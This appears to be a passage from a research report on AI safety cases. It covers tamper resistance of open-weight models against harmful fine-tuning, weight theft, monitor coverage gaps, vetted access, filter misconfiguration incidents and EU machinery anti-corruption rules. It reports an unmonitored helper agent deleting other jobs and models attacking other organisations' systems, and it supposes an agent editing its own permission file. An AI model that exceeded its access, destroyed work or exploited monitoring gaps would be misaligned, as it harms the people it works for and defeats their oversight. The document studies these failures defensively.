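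*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the Deep Ignorance models were slow to relearn because they lacked knowledge. The same model can have many sets of weights that give identical answers but learn at different speeds. By switching between such sets, which takes little computation, the researchers got a filtered model to learn its training questions almost as well as an unfiltered one in the same number of steps. They also made an unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, though it had lost no knowledge. The experiments were short, and on new questions the faster filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one, 54% to 60%. Filtering may therefore retain some benefit, but slow relearning in one test doesn't prove that relearning will be slow under other attacks.

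Other researchers have tried to improve on filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests removing individual words from the training data instead of whole documents. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing this took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing a standard unlearning method. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training that confines unwanted knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete. Restoring the deleted knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as restoring it after strict filtering.

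Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of the filtered-out documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, their harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They adjusted the weights this way at every fiftieth step of the original training. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model match an unfiltered one.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
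|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20 for the largest model, and this advantage grew with model size. Even then, the attacker needed only about a ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion tokens that the largest model was trained on.

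Tamper resistance therefore lets a developer claim that restoring the ability takes at least a certain amount of money, data and skill, but it doesn't yet support an inability claim. This may be enough to stop a careless hobbyist. Against determined attackers it is weaker than the price suggests, because once one of them has spent, say, $200,000 on data and uploaded the restored model, everyone else can get it for free.

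O'Brien and colleagues think such methods are also useful for closed models. If a developer extensively fine-tunes its own model to bring out a dangerous ability and the ability still doesn't appear, that is good evidence that the model lacks it. The developer's safety case would then depend less on its filters and on keeping the weights from being stolen.

### Protecting the evidence

An inability claim requires control over the tests that support it, though not over the published model. An employee who wanted a release to go ahead could make a dangerous model look safe by deleting a high score, stopping the harmful fine-tuning early or raising the threshold. The developer can guard against this by keeping test records that nobody can edit unnoticed, and by having people outside the release team run the tests and set the threshold.

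The developer also has to show that it tested the model it published. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, which they describe as similar in ability to the final one. That version is probably a good approximation, but the claim about the published model then depends on their judgement that the two are similar, as well as on the scores.

Proud and Fram found that saving a model can change it. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and publish the weights as 16-bit numbers, and the rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In some of their unlearning runs, the effect of unlearning was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the version still in training. A developer who tested only the training version would have overestimated the safeguard. Testing the exact file intended for release avoids this problem. The developer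 can then digitally sign that file so that anyone who downloads it can check that it is the one the testers examined.

The tests themselves create a security risk because they produce a version of the model trained to do harm. OpenAI did not publish its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss and has to keep them from leaking, so even a developer that releases its main model's weights needs access controls for the copies it fine-tuned for testing.

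Once the weights are public, outsiders can repeat the tests without relying on the developer's records, as Rosati and colleagues did with the Deep Ignorance models. If they find a mistake, it is too late to withdraw the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends audits with full access to the weights and treats worst-case tests under harmful fine-tuning as necessary for release. Auditors who receive the weights before the public can still stop a release, as long as they also keep their copy secure.

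## Frontier models that rely on guarded weights and vetted users

A developer that keeps its model's weights on its own computers can filter the model's replies, choose who uses it and cut off anyone who misuses it. The developer can therefore argue that a model with dangerous abilities is acceptably safe. The publisher of an open-weight model can hardly make this argument. But the argument holds only while the weights stay on the developer's computers and the safeguards stay on. The leading developers of closed models accept this and treat security as part of their safety arguments.

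### Google DeepMind's argument against misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from AI systems that match highly skilled people at most mental work. It defines misuse as a user deliberately getting the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.

They describe two kinds of safety case against misuse. An inability case rests on an inability claim, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, and needs no further safeguards. A red-teamed case accepts that the model has dangerous abilities and uses simulated attacks to argue that the safeguards are strong enough. In outline, a red-teamed case runs like this:

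1. The model has an ability that could help someone cause severe harm.
2. An attacker can reach that ability by using the developer's service or by stealing the weights.
3. On the service, training makes the model decline harmful requests, monitoring catches people who keep trying, and access restrictions reserve dangerous abilities for vetted users.
4. Security measures stop thieves from taking the weights.
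5. Attackers therefore can't get enough access to cause severe harm.

The table shows what happens to the argument when one control fails. Any such case also needs control over the other safeguards' settings, which the last row covers.

| Control that fails | What the attacker gains | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | A model willing to help | Monitoring and access restrictions |
| Monitoring | Unlimited attempts that nobody notices | Trained refusals and access restrictions |
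| Access restrictions | A version meant for vetted users | Refusals and monitoring, if that version has them |
| Weight security | A private copy that nobody monitors | Trained refusals, until the thief fine-tunes them away |
| Control over settings | A service with some safeguards switched off | Any safeguard with separate administrators |

Weight security matters most because a thief avoids the monitoring and the access restrictions together. Suppose an attacker has a chance *r* of getting past the trained refusals, *m* of escaping the monitoring, *v* of getting past the vetting and *w* of stealing the weights. If these chances are independent, the attacker's overall chance of reaching the dangerous ability is

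1 − (1 − *r* × *m* × *v*)(1 − *w*).

If we use invented values of 10% for each safeguard on the service and 5% for theft, the result is about 5.1%. Making monitoring ten times better lowers it only to 5.0%, while halving the chance of theft lowers it to 2.6%.

The chances are not really independent, since one administrator may control both the monitoring and the vetting. Better safeguards on the service may also make theft of the weights more likely. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal them to grow as it closes other ways of extracting a model's abilities, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security specialist's commentary on the company's latest published assessment of its own risks.

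Shah and colleagues want the people who simulate attacks to work separately from those who build the safeguards. They would also give these testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds, because a real attacker may try much harder. They acknowledge that such tests measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, and that more research is needed to connect this difficulty to the overall risk.

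Evidence from Anthropic suggests that human testers can understate the danger. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated attack tool with outsiders who had competed for rewards in tests of its biological weapons filters. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the tool beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. As with open-weight models, better attacks can weaken a safety claim even if nobody changes the AI system.

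### How hard the weights should be to steal

In 2024 the US research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which gave developers a common scale for rating protection against theft. Each of the scale's five levels corresponds to the most capable attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
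| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

The scale lets a developer state a security premise precisely enough for auditors to examine, such as "no criminal gang is likely to steal the weights." No company can support the broader claim that nobody will steal them.

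RAND's scale concerns theft, so it only partly covers changes to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, uses the scale but also covers modification. For its more serious thresholds, it recommends making it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause catastrophe by gaining unauthorised access to models or modifying them.

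### What the developers promise

Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do, whatever its competitors do, from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain its present protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft, and safeguards that are hard to get round |
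| Replace scarce experts in designing new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses | Security at roughly SL4 |
| Sabotage important work, given wide access | Report on the model's abilities, its tendencies and the monitoring | Limits on internal access, code review and monitoring |
| Automate or greatly speed up research, including AI research | Develop much stronger security and keep central records of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access |

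ASL-3 falls short of SL4. It covers attacks by criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, according to ai.rud.is, but not by sophisticated insiders or states that use newly discovered flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can yet keep out those attackers. Anthropic could therefore carry out its plan in full and still lack the security it considers necessary for a model that could replace weapons experts.

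Anthropic argues that one company can't solve the problem alone. It expected some later safeguards, such as those against misuse by states, to be difficult or impossible without action by others. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026 it has promised delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable models or all its relevant competitors have strong protections.

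Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 in May 2025. The policy had previously excluded only those working for states. The company reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from people bypassing its filters than from theft. It therefore expected the few employees able to steal a model to hardly change the risk.

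That reasoning works for an employee who keeps the copy, but not for one who publishes it, because anyone could then use the model without Anthropic's filters. It also doesn't cover an employee who leaves the weights in place and turns off a filter. Anthropic kept basic insider risk within scope, however, so its controls should still stop an ordinary employee acting alone.

Many of those controls resemble the remedies in the earlier cases. Anthropic described more than 100 controls in 2025, including a requirement that two people approve any access to the weights, stricter procedures for changes, and a list of programs that may run on staff computers. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A one-terabyte file would take a little over two hours to leave at 125 megabytes per second, but more than eleven days at one megabyte per second. The delay gives the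 security team time to notice and stop a theft.

In another project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether replies come from the approved model's weights. It also began signing its internal token traffic so that it can detect alterations. The signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault. In the Grok case, xAI had no comparable check on the text that reached the model. Anthropic's prototype would catch a substituted model but not a misconfigured filter, which needs a separate check.

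The rest of Anthropic's security programme has had mixed results. Anthropic postponed part of its research on extreme security from May to September 2026 to strengthen its existing systems. It also doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years, the period in which very powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built trial versions of these isolated environments, but without physical security to match, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon.

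OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds describe what a model can do, but don't in themselves specify which attackers its security must withstand. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical rating, for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating makes security during development part of the safety argument, because a dangerous model can do harm before it is released.

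Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026. She puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the stronger safeguards to early evidence about Astra and to an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

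Google DeepMind tests its models for dangerous abilities under its Frontier Safety Framework and adds security and other safeguards if it finds them. The February 2025 version recommended roughly SL2 for models that substantially help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. On RAND's scale, SL2 is not designed to stop criminal gangs, insiders or states. Shah and colleagues nevertheless want to limit how many people can access the weights without someone else's approval. They propose giving researchers software to train and test a model without handling its weights, so that security staff have fewer points of access to protect.

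The companies also differ on which abilities require safeguards. A dangerous level of hacking ability triggers OpenAI's strictest category, whereas Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Even without one, Anthropic held back its Mythos 5 model from general release because of its hacking ability.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls that protect the company's model weights, including network segmentation, hardware security keys and hourly identity checks for people with special rights. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten and didn't identify the six, as ai.rud.is points out. The redactions may keep useful information from thieves, but they also prevent outsiders from judging the premise that the weights are secure.

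Independent reviewers could read the full version. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that meets the threshold for automating AI research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, may also request a review. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report and recommends that it do so next time.

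The evaluation organisation METR reviewed part of the first risk report, published in February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. The review did not cover weight security. A METR employee also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed.

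Security controls that limit who can leak the details of a safety case can also reduce the number of employees able to check it for mistakes. Under its policy until July 2026, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises that version to at least 200 employees, and a version with minimal redactions to the rest.

Thezvi also objects that good security would prevent theft, and perhaps some misuse by employees, but would do little about an AI system that escapes human control or progress that is too fast for society to handle. The objection is fair, because guarded weights support only some premises of a safety case.

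### The case for vetted users

A chemist at a paint factory and a would-be poisoner might ask a model the same question about toxic fumes. A filter based only on the question has to treat them alike, so it either frustrates the chemist or helps the poisoner. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that developers can avoid this choice by checking who is asking. Information in the conversation about the user's purpose is unreliable because an attacker can invent it.

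Wybitul proposes that the developer define categories of risky knowledge, train a classifier to recognise them in the model's replies, and check whether the user has the credentials for the category detected. Everyday questions and general programming would require no credentials. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require proof of affiliation with a recognised institution, through a work email address and confirmation from an authorised representative. Outside companies that already verify identities would check the credentials.

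If the classifier assigns a high probability that a reply is in a restricted category, an unverified user gets a refusal that lists the required credentials. In borderline cases the model continues, and the system keeps a fuller log for later review. Verified users get an answer, which the system logs. The model would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

Wybitul also proposes building the classifier into the model. During training, only examples from a restricted field, such as virology, would shape a small module of the network. The model would then have to activate that module to use its knowledge of the field, and this activation would trigger the credentials check. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a large model, so developers would have to start with separate classifiers.

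Anthropic already exempts some customers from its filters. It said in 2025 that its staff vetted each one individually, looking at whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information. The customer's security matters because an intruder who takes over a vetted account also gains its exemption.

In August 2026, two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had identical weights. Fable 5 was generally available with broader filters, while Mythos 5 was available only by invitation to organisations working to secure critical software. The safety claim for Fable 5 therefore depended more on its filters, while the claim for Mythos 5 depended more on who was given access. Anyone able to move an account from one model to the other could change which claim applied without changing the weights.

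Under the principle of least privilege, each exemption would cover only what the user needs. A virologist who needs detailed answers about viral proteins doesn't need a model that will also attack computer networks. An exemption can also expire when the project ends. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often trigger the safety monitors, which would let a developer withdraw access from someone it vetted correctly but who later turned out to be dangerous.

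### Burdens, privacy and borrowed accounts

Vetting can turn away many honest people for each dangerous one. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access to advanced biology answers and ten of them mean harm. If vetting misjudges 5% of the honest applicants and 5% of the dangerous ones, it turns away about 5,000 honest people and nine or ten dangerous ones. This may be worthwhile if the danger is a pandemic, since the honest people could still use the ordinary version. It is harder to justify for lesser harms.

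The burden is also uneven. A university can confirm that a researcher works there, but an independent researcher or a small company in a poor country may have nobody the developer trusts to vouch for them. Wybitul acknowledges the unequal access, the loss of privacy and the friction from misclassified replies, and expects better verification and classifiers to reduce them. Better classifiers would reduce the friction, but they would not help a competent person who has no institution.

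Logging helps safety because a single request rarely reveals a plan. Anthropic intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days to find patterns across many requests. Some customers chose its service on the condition that it kept nothing. Ai.rud.is predicts that heavily regulated customers will object and perhaps leave. A hospital that can't allow its records to stay on another company's computers might have to settle for a less capable model.

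A credentials check identifies the person who opened the account, who may not be the person now using it. The holder can lend or resell the account, or a thief can take it. Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's account or access key against that customer, and detected several of these attacks only by comparing requests over time. Tying an account to a physical security key makes casual sharing harder, but a holder who wants to sell access can hand over the key too.

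Restrictions on one model achieve little if attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, a freely available model, is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, vetting the users of Mythos 5 mainly inconveniences honest ones. Vetting helps most while the restricted model is much more capable than those anyone can download.

### Contractors with the filters off

Unapproved people gained access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. Anthropic disclosed this in an August 2026 report, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview, without its biological filters, for about two weeks. Anthropic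 found no theft of weights or customer data.

The company ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but detection took weeks and relied on someone else. As with the safety controllers in Saudi Arabia, the length of the lapse depended almost entirely on how long people took to notice it.

A larger failure involved no intruder. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use disabled Anthropic's biological filters for all traffic on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted these people, many of them without any screening that could stop even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

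The setting that disabled the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, which removed the means of noticing that they were off.

Anthropic later had another model search the saved conversations, and it flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from contractors it had asked to test the model with harmful requests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The review is reassuring about the outcome, but it doesn't make the safety claim valid for those eleven months.

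Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the filters were off. It had not considered the contractors' platforms when it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August it corrected that rating to low and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps of this kind existed.

This is the clearest case so far of a configuration error undermining a published safety assessment. The assessors' evidence about the filters could have been sound and still not have applied to 50,000 people. Comparing the approved settings with the running ones on every route to the model, including the contractors' platforms, would have exposed the gap in days. If Anthropic had done the vetting itself, there would have been less danger in the meantime.

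### Internal versions with fewer safeguards

Developers also run versions of their models that the public never sees, and they have good reasons to turn off safeguards in some of them. Testers checking whether a model can help make a weapon need a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI's researchers made one when they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. Engineers who repair a filter also have to see what it blocks.

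A safety claim about the public product doesn't cover these versions, because it may rest on filters they lack or tests they have not been through. Anthropic's August report mentions a model, called only Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company uses it internally, has no plans to release it and has not put it through the full set of pre-release tests.

In September 2026, Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI warned that the tests developers publish may not represent how they use their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged running models without their usual safeguards during tests in which the models attacked other organisations' computers. Chan thought missing safeguards might have contributed to some recent incidents, though he didn't say which.

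OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different protections for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI confines models to isolated environments during research, tests their behavior and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against large-scale misuse for public release. The company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. A safety case for internal use therefore has to rely on isolation and monitoring, whereas a safety case for public release can rely on filters.

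The value of monitoring depends on its coverage. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors examined 25% of the high-impact actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of everything else. If a model took 100 harmful actions and the monitor sampled each independently, it would almost certainly examine at least one at the 25% rate, but the chance would be 18% at 0.2% and 2% at 0.02%. A second monitor covered all the recorded reasoning from common agents, so overall coverage was better than the first monitor's alone.

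Some internal use fell outside both monitors. One employee, whose AI use Anthropic did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. A helper agent then deleted a large number of other jobs, and Anthropic learned of the unmonitored agents only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm it. It has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, though monitoring still doesn't cover every employee.

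Shah and colleagues recommend treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and close monitoring, in case training has failed to make it safe. The same precautions would apply to the people who run it. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give employees only temporary access to the weights, with the fewest rights necessary, after they stated a reason, used a hardware key and obtained a colleague's approval (Anthropic, 2026). A developer could apply these rules to any version tested with its filters off, and set that version to stop working when the test ends.

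The person in charge is the hardest to restrict. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends in its policy that developers limit every insider's ability to break the rules on internal use, "up to and including the company's CEO". At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to keep comprehensive records and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. Such records could show that a chief executive had used an unfiltered model, but couldn't prevent that use.

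## The European rule on protecting machine safety functions from corruption

Anthropic and OpenAI largely choose their own security rules and can change them, but companies that sell machines in the European Union will soon have less choice. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, makes protection against tampering a condition of sale, in the same annex that requires emergency stops and guards over moving parts. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, a notice from the Swedish research institute RISE.

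Machinery usually has a drive system and at least one moving part, so the regulation doesn't cover the retailer's chat assistant. It would cover a robot arm in the retailer's warehouse that packs tins of paint at up to two metres per second. Suppose a safety controller limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second when a laser scanner detects someone within two metres. Under the regulation, this speed limit is a safety function because it serves a protective measure and its failure could increase a risk.

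### What the regulation requires

Point 1.1.9 of the regulation's Annex III has the title "Protection against corruption". The table applies its requirements to the robot.

| Requirement | What it means for the robot |
|---|---|
| Connecting another device, on site or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation | A technician's laptop can't make the arm move dangerously |
| Hardware that gives access to safety-critical software must have adequate protection, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in it | The service port has a lock or a login, and opening it leaves a trace |
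| The manufacturer must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption | The protection covers the controller's program, the 250-millimetre figure and the two-metre zone |
| The machine must be able to show at all times which software it needs to operate safely | A screen lists the versions on the controller and the scanner |
| The machine must collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in its software, and of changes to its software or configuration | A log records the technician's update as well as an intruder's |

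The requirement to record legitimate interventions matters because an intruder who logs in with a stolen password appears to be an authorized technician. The records would also preserve evidence of approved changes that cause harm, as OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did.

Point 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. An employee of the retailer may not count as a third party, but point 1.1.9 covers intentional corruption by anyone. Point 1.2.1 also requires a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine goes on sale. The log must remain available for five years after each upload.

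That log exists exclusively to prove compliance when a national authority asks for it. Nobody has to read it before then, so it can end up being used only to explain an injury after it happens. The regulation requires adequate protection to prevent corruption, but its logging rules don't ensure that corruption is detected in time.

### Machines that learn

Under point 1.2.1, the manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. A coding agent that edits its own permission file would break an equivalent rule for software.

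How hard the rule is to meet depends on where the learning takes place. If the robot learns faster ways to pack tins, the manufacturer can put the speed limit in a separate controller that the learning program can't write to. Whatever movement the program requests, the controller will still hold the arm to 250 millimetres per second when someone is near. The safety claim is control-based, so it doesn't depend on what the program has learned.

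Suppose the manufacturer replaces the laser scanner with a camera and a neural network that recognises people. The network's weights are then part of the safety function, and presumably count as safety-critical data that the manufacturer has to identify and protect, although point 1.1.9 doesn't mention weights. If the network keeps learning in the warehouse, the manufacturer also has to show that no update could make it overlook a person. Nobody can be sure of that by inspecting an update to millions of weights. The practical solution is to freeze the weights at the factory and treat each new version as a software change that needs testing and approval.

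The regulation adds three requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. They must be able to record data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The wording leaves some doubt about whether these requirements cover a network with frozen weights, which was produced by machine learning but no longer evolves.

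Part A of the regulation's Annex I includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. Manufacturers of anything in Part A must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Under the less strict Part B, manufacturers can assess their own products if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are technical standards written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements it covers.

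### The draft standard and its vote

The regulation requires "adequate" protection and leaves the details to a standard, EN 50742. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standardisation, is writing the standard and finished its public consultation on a first full draft in February 2026. In April it aimed to publish the standard in October, and the European Commission hoped to cite it before January 2027.

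IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports in *Planned standard for protection against corruption* that by 5 October national standards bodies were voting on a final draft. No result appears to be public yet. Manufacturers may therefore have to meet the law in January without a standard to follow, in which case some makers of Part B machines would need a notified body.

Many manufacturers anticipated the difficulty. In position papers, they and others asked the Commission to delay points 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 so that they would start at the same time as the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products. The Commission replied in April that it did not foresee a delay. A manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B" anyway, and the Commission took note of the suggestion.

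CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the consultation draft, shows how the committee interprets the law, though the final draft may differ in detail. It defines an intervention as a legitimate or illegitimate action or event that modifies or interrupts what the machine does by changing software or data. Updating the robot's controller is an intervention, but walking into the scanner's zone is not. The draft defines corruption as an accidental or illegitimate modification of the machine's data that could result in a hazardous situation.

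A deliberate and authorised change is therefore never corruption, however dangerous it is. If the retailer's maintenance manager is authorised to change the speed limit and raises it to 1,000 millimetres per second to pack more tins, the machine has to record the change, but the draft standard's protections against corruption would not stop it. The regulation forbids the change under its rule against operators changing settings dangerously, but CENELEC designed the standard to cover only the parts of point 1.2.1 on malicious attempts and on the log. A manufacturer could follow every clause of the standard and still have to find its own way of meeting the rule on operators and learning machines. For the robot, the controller could reject any limit above 250 millimetres per second, whoever enters it.

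The draft applies to any machine with a connection that can exchange information, including Wi-Fi, a card reader, a single wire and even the power supply wires. A simple drilling machine with no possible connection is exempt. Machines installed before the standard's publication are also exempt, so factories will contain unprotected machines for decades.

### From a hazard to a list of controls

Manufacturers can choose between two approaches. Approach A is a self-contained set of requirements for companies that don't already use an industrial security standard. Its steps for the robot would be roughly these.

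1. The manufacturer assesses the robot's risks under EN ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. It finds that the arm could break a worker's skull, and it chooses the speed limit as a protective measure.
2. It describes the security context, which is the protection that the robot can expect from its surroundings. The warehouse has locked doors, but the retailer wants the manufacturer to maintain the robot over the internet.
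3. It carries out a threat assessment, looking for ways in which someone could defeat the speed limit. An intruder could change the figure of 250, shrink the two-metre zone, load a new program, or send the controller false messages that the floor is empty.
4. It removes the vulnerabilities it can, for example by disabling a port that only its developers used. It adds protection such as a login to the interfaces that remain. If any weakness is left, the instructions have to tell the retailer how to compensate for it, perhaps by keeping the robot on a trusted network.
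5. It gives the speed limit a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3 and applies at least the controls for that level.

The level depends on how much the safety function reduces the risk and how likely a threat is to succeed. Level 0 applies to completely isolated safety systems and has no specific requirements. Level 1 applies to functions that someone could attack only under very specific circumstances, and level 2 to those where an attack is reasonably likely. Level 3 applies where an attack is highly likely or almost certain, and CENELEC's example is an internet connection. If the worst injury were a bruise, which heals, the manufacturer might choose one level lower. The internet-connected robot stays at level 3 because it could break someone's skull.

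| Control | SRSL 1 | SRSL 2 | SRSL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of people, programs and devices | Authenticate them | Authenticate them | Authenticate each one uniquely |
| Permission to make changes | Required | Required | Required, with specific rights, for example by job |
| Integrity of software and settings | Check at start-up | Check at start-up and periodically | The same, using cryptography |
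| Start-up process | Check its integrity | Check its integrity | Secure boot, for example with signed software |
| Messages | Verify their integrity | Verify their integrity | Use protocols that reject altered or replayed messages |
| Origin of new safety software | No requirement | Verify at installation | Verify at installation with cryptographic signatures |
| Physical tampering | Detect it | Detect it | Detect it |

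The safety requirements thus include access control and integrity checks from level 1 upwards. A system that let people load programs without authentication, as the Triton intruders did, would fail even level 1. But an intruder who had taken over an authorised workstation might pass the login at level 3, and no level requires a second person to approve a change.

At levels 1 and 2, the draft allows an ordinary checksum for the integrity check, although an intruder could replace the checksum along with the settings. This seems too weak for level 2, where the manufacturer expects an attack to be reasonably likely. The draft also sets no interval for the periodic checks. A robot arm can move two metres in a second, so even a check every minute would come too late if an intruder removed the speed limit while someone was standing beside it. Against that threat, the manufacturer has to rely on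 the login, the signatures and the limits on who can make changes.

Security measures can also make a machine more dangerous, and the draft forbids any that harm its functional safety. Suppose the controller takes 50 milliseconds to verify the signature on a message that someone has entered the zone. An arm moving at two metres per second travels another ten centimetres in that time. The manufacturer would have to verify messages faster or start slowing the arm when people are further away.

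### What the log has to contain

The draft requires the machine to record changes to safety settings and safety software, to software that displays safety instructions, and to the operator's screen if a wrong setting there could create a hazard. The machine must keep each record for at least five years and protect the log from tampering. If digital records aren't reasonably practicable, physical evidence such as a broken seal is acceptable.

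At minimum, a log entry must indicate the type of intervention and allow someone to put events in order, for example with a timestamp. The log must also show if anyone has deleted an entry. The entry need not name the person or give the old and new values, so an investigator might learn that somebody changed a safety setting on the robot at 9:14 on a Tuesday, but not that the manager raised the limit from 250 to 1,000. The machine also need not record attempts that change nothing, so the log might omit a hundred failed logins the night before an attack. A manufacturer who wants the log to support a safety case should also record names, values and failed attempts.

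The draft doesn't address the user's role. Staff at the Saudi plant left key switches in program mode, and better design would have helped only if it had removed the need for them or warned the operators. The retailer still has to decide who gets a login for the robot and who reads the log, and its own safety case has to cover those decisions.

### The route through IEC 62443

Approach B is for manufacturers that already use IEC 62443, an international series of security standards for industrial control systems. They must follow its rules for secure product development and meet selected requirements for whole systems and for components. The series has four levels of protection. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, level 2 against deliberate attackers with simple means and general skills, and level 4 against attackers with sophisticated means and extensive resources.

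The draft sets level 2 for most of its selected requirements, including those on identity, permissions, integrity and availability. It sets level 1 for separating networks and responding to events. Components must also follow the principle of least privilege, which Approach A does not state as a separate requirement.

Approach B has no confidentiality requirements. That is reasonable for the robot, since an intruder who only reads the figure of 250 hasn't endangered anyone. But a thief who copies a frontier model's weights escapes most of the safeguards at once. The controls a safety claim needs therefore depend on whether unauthorized reading, as well as unauthorized changes, could make the claim fail.

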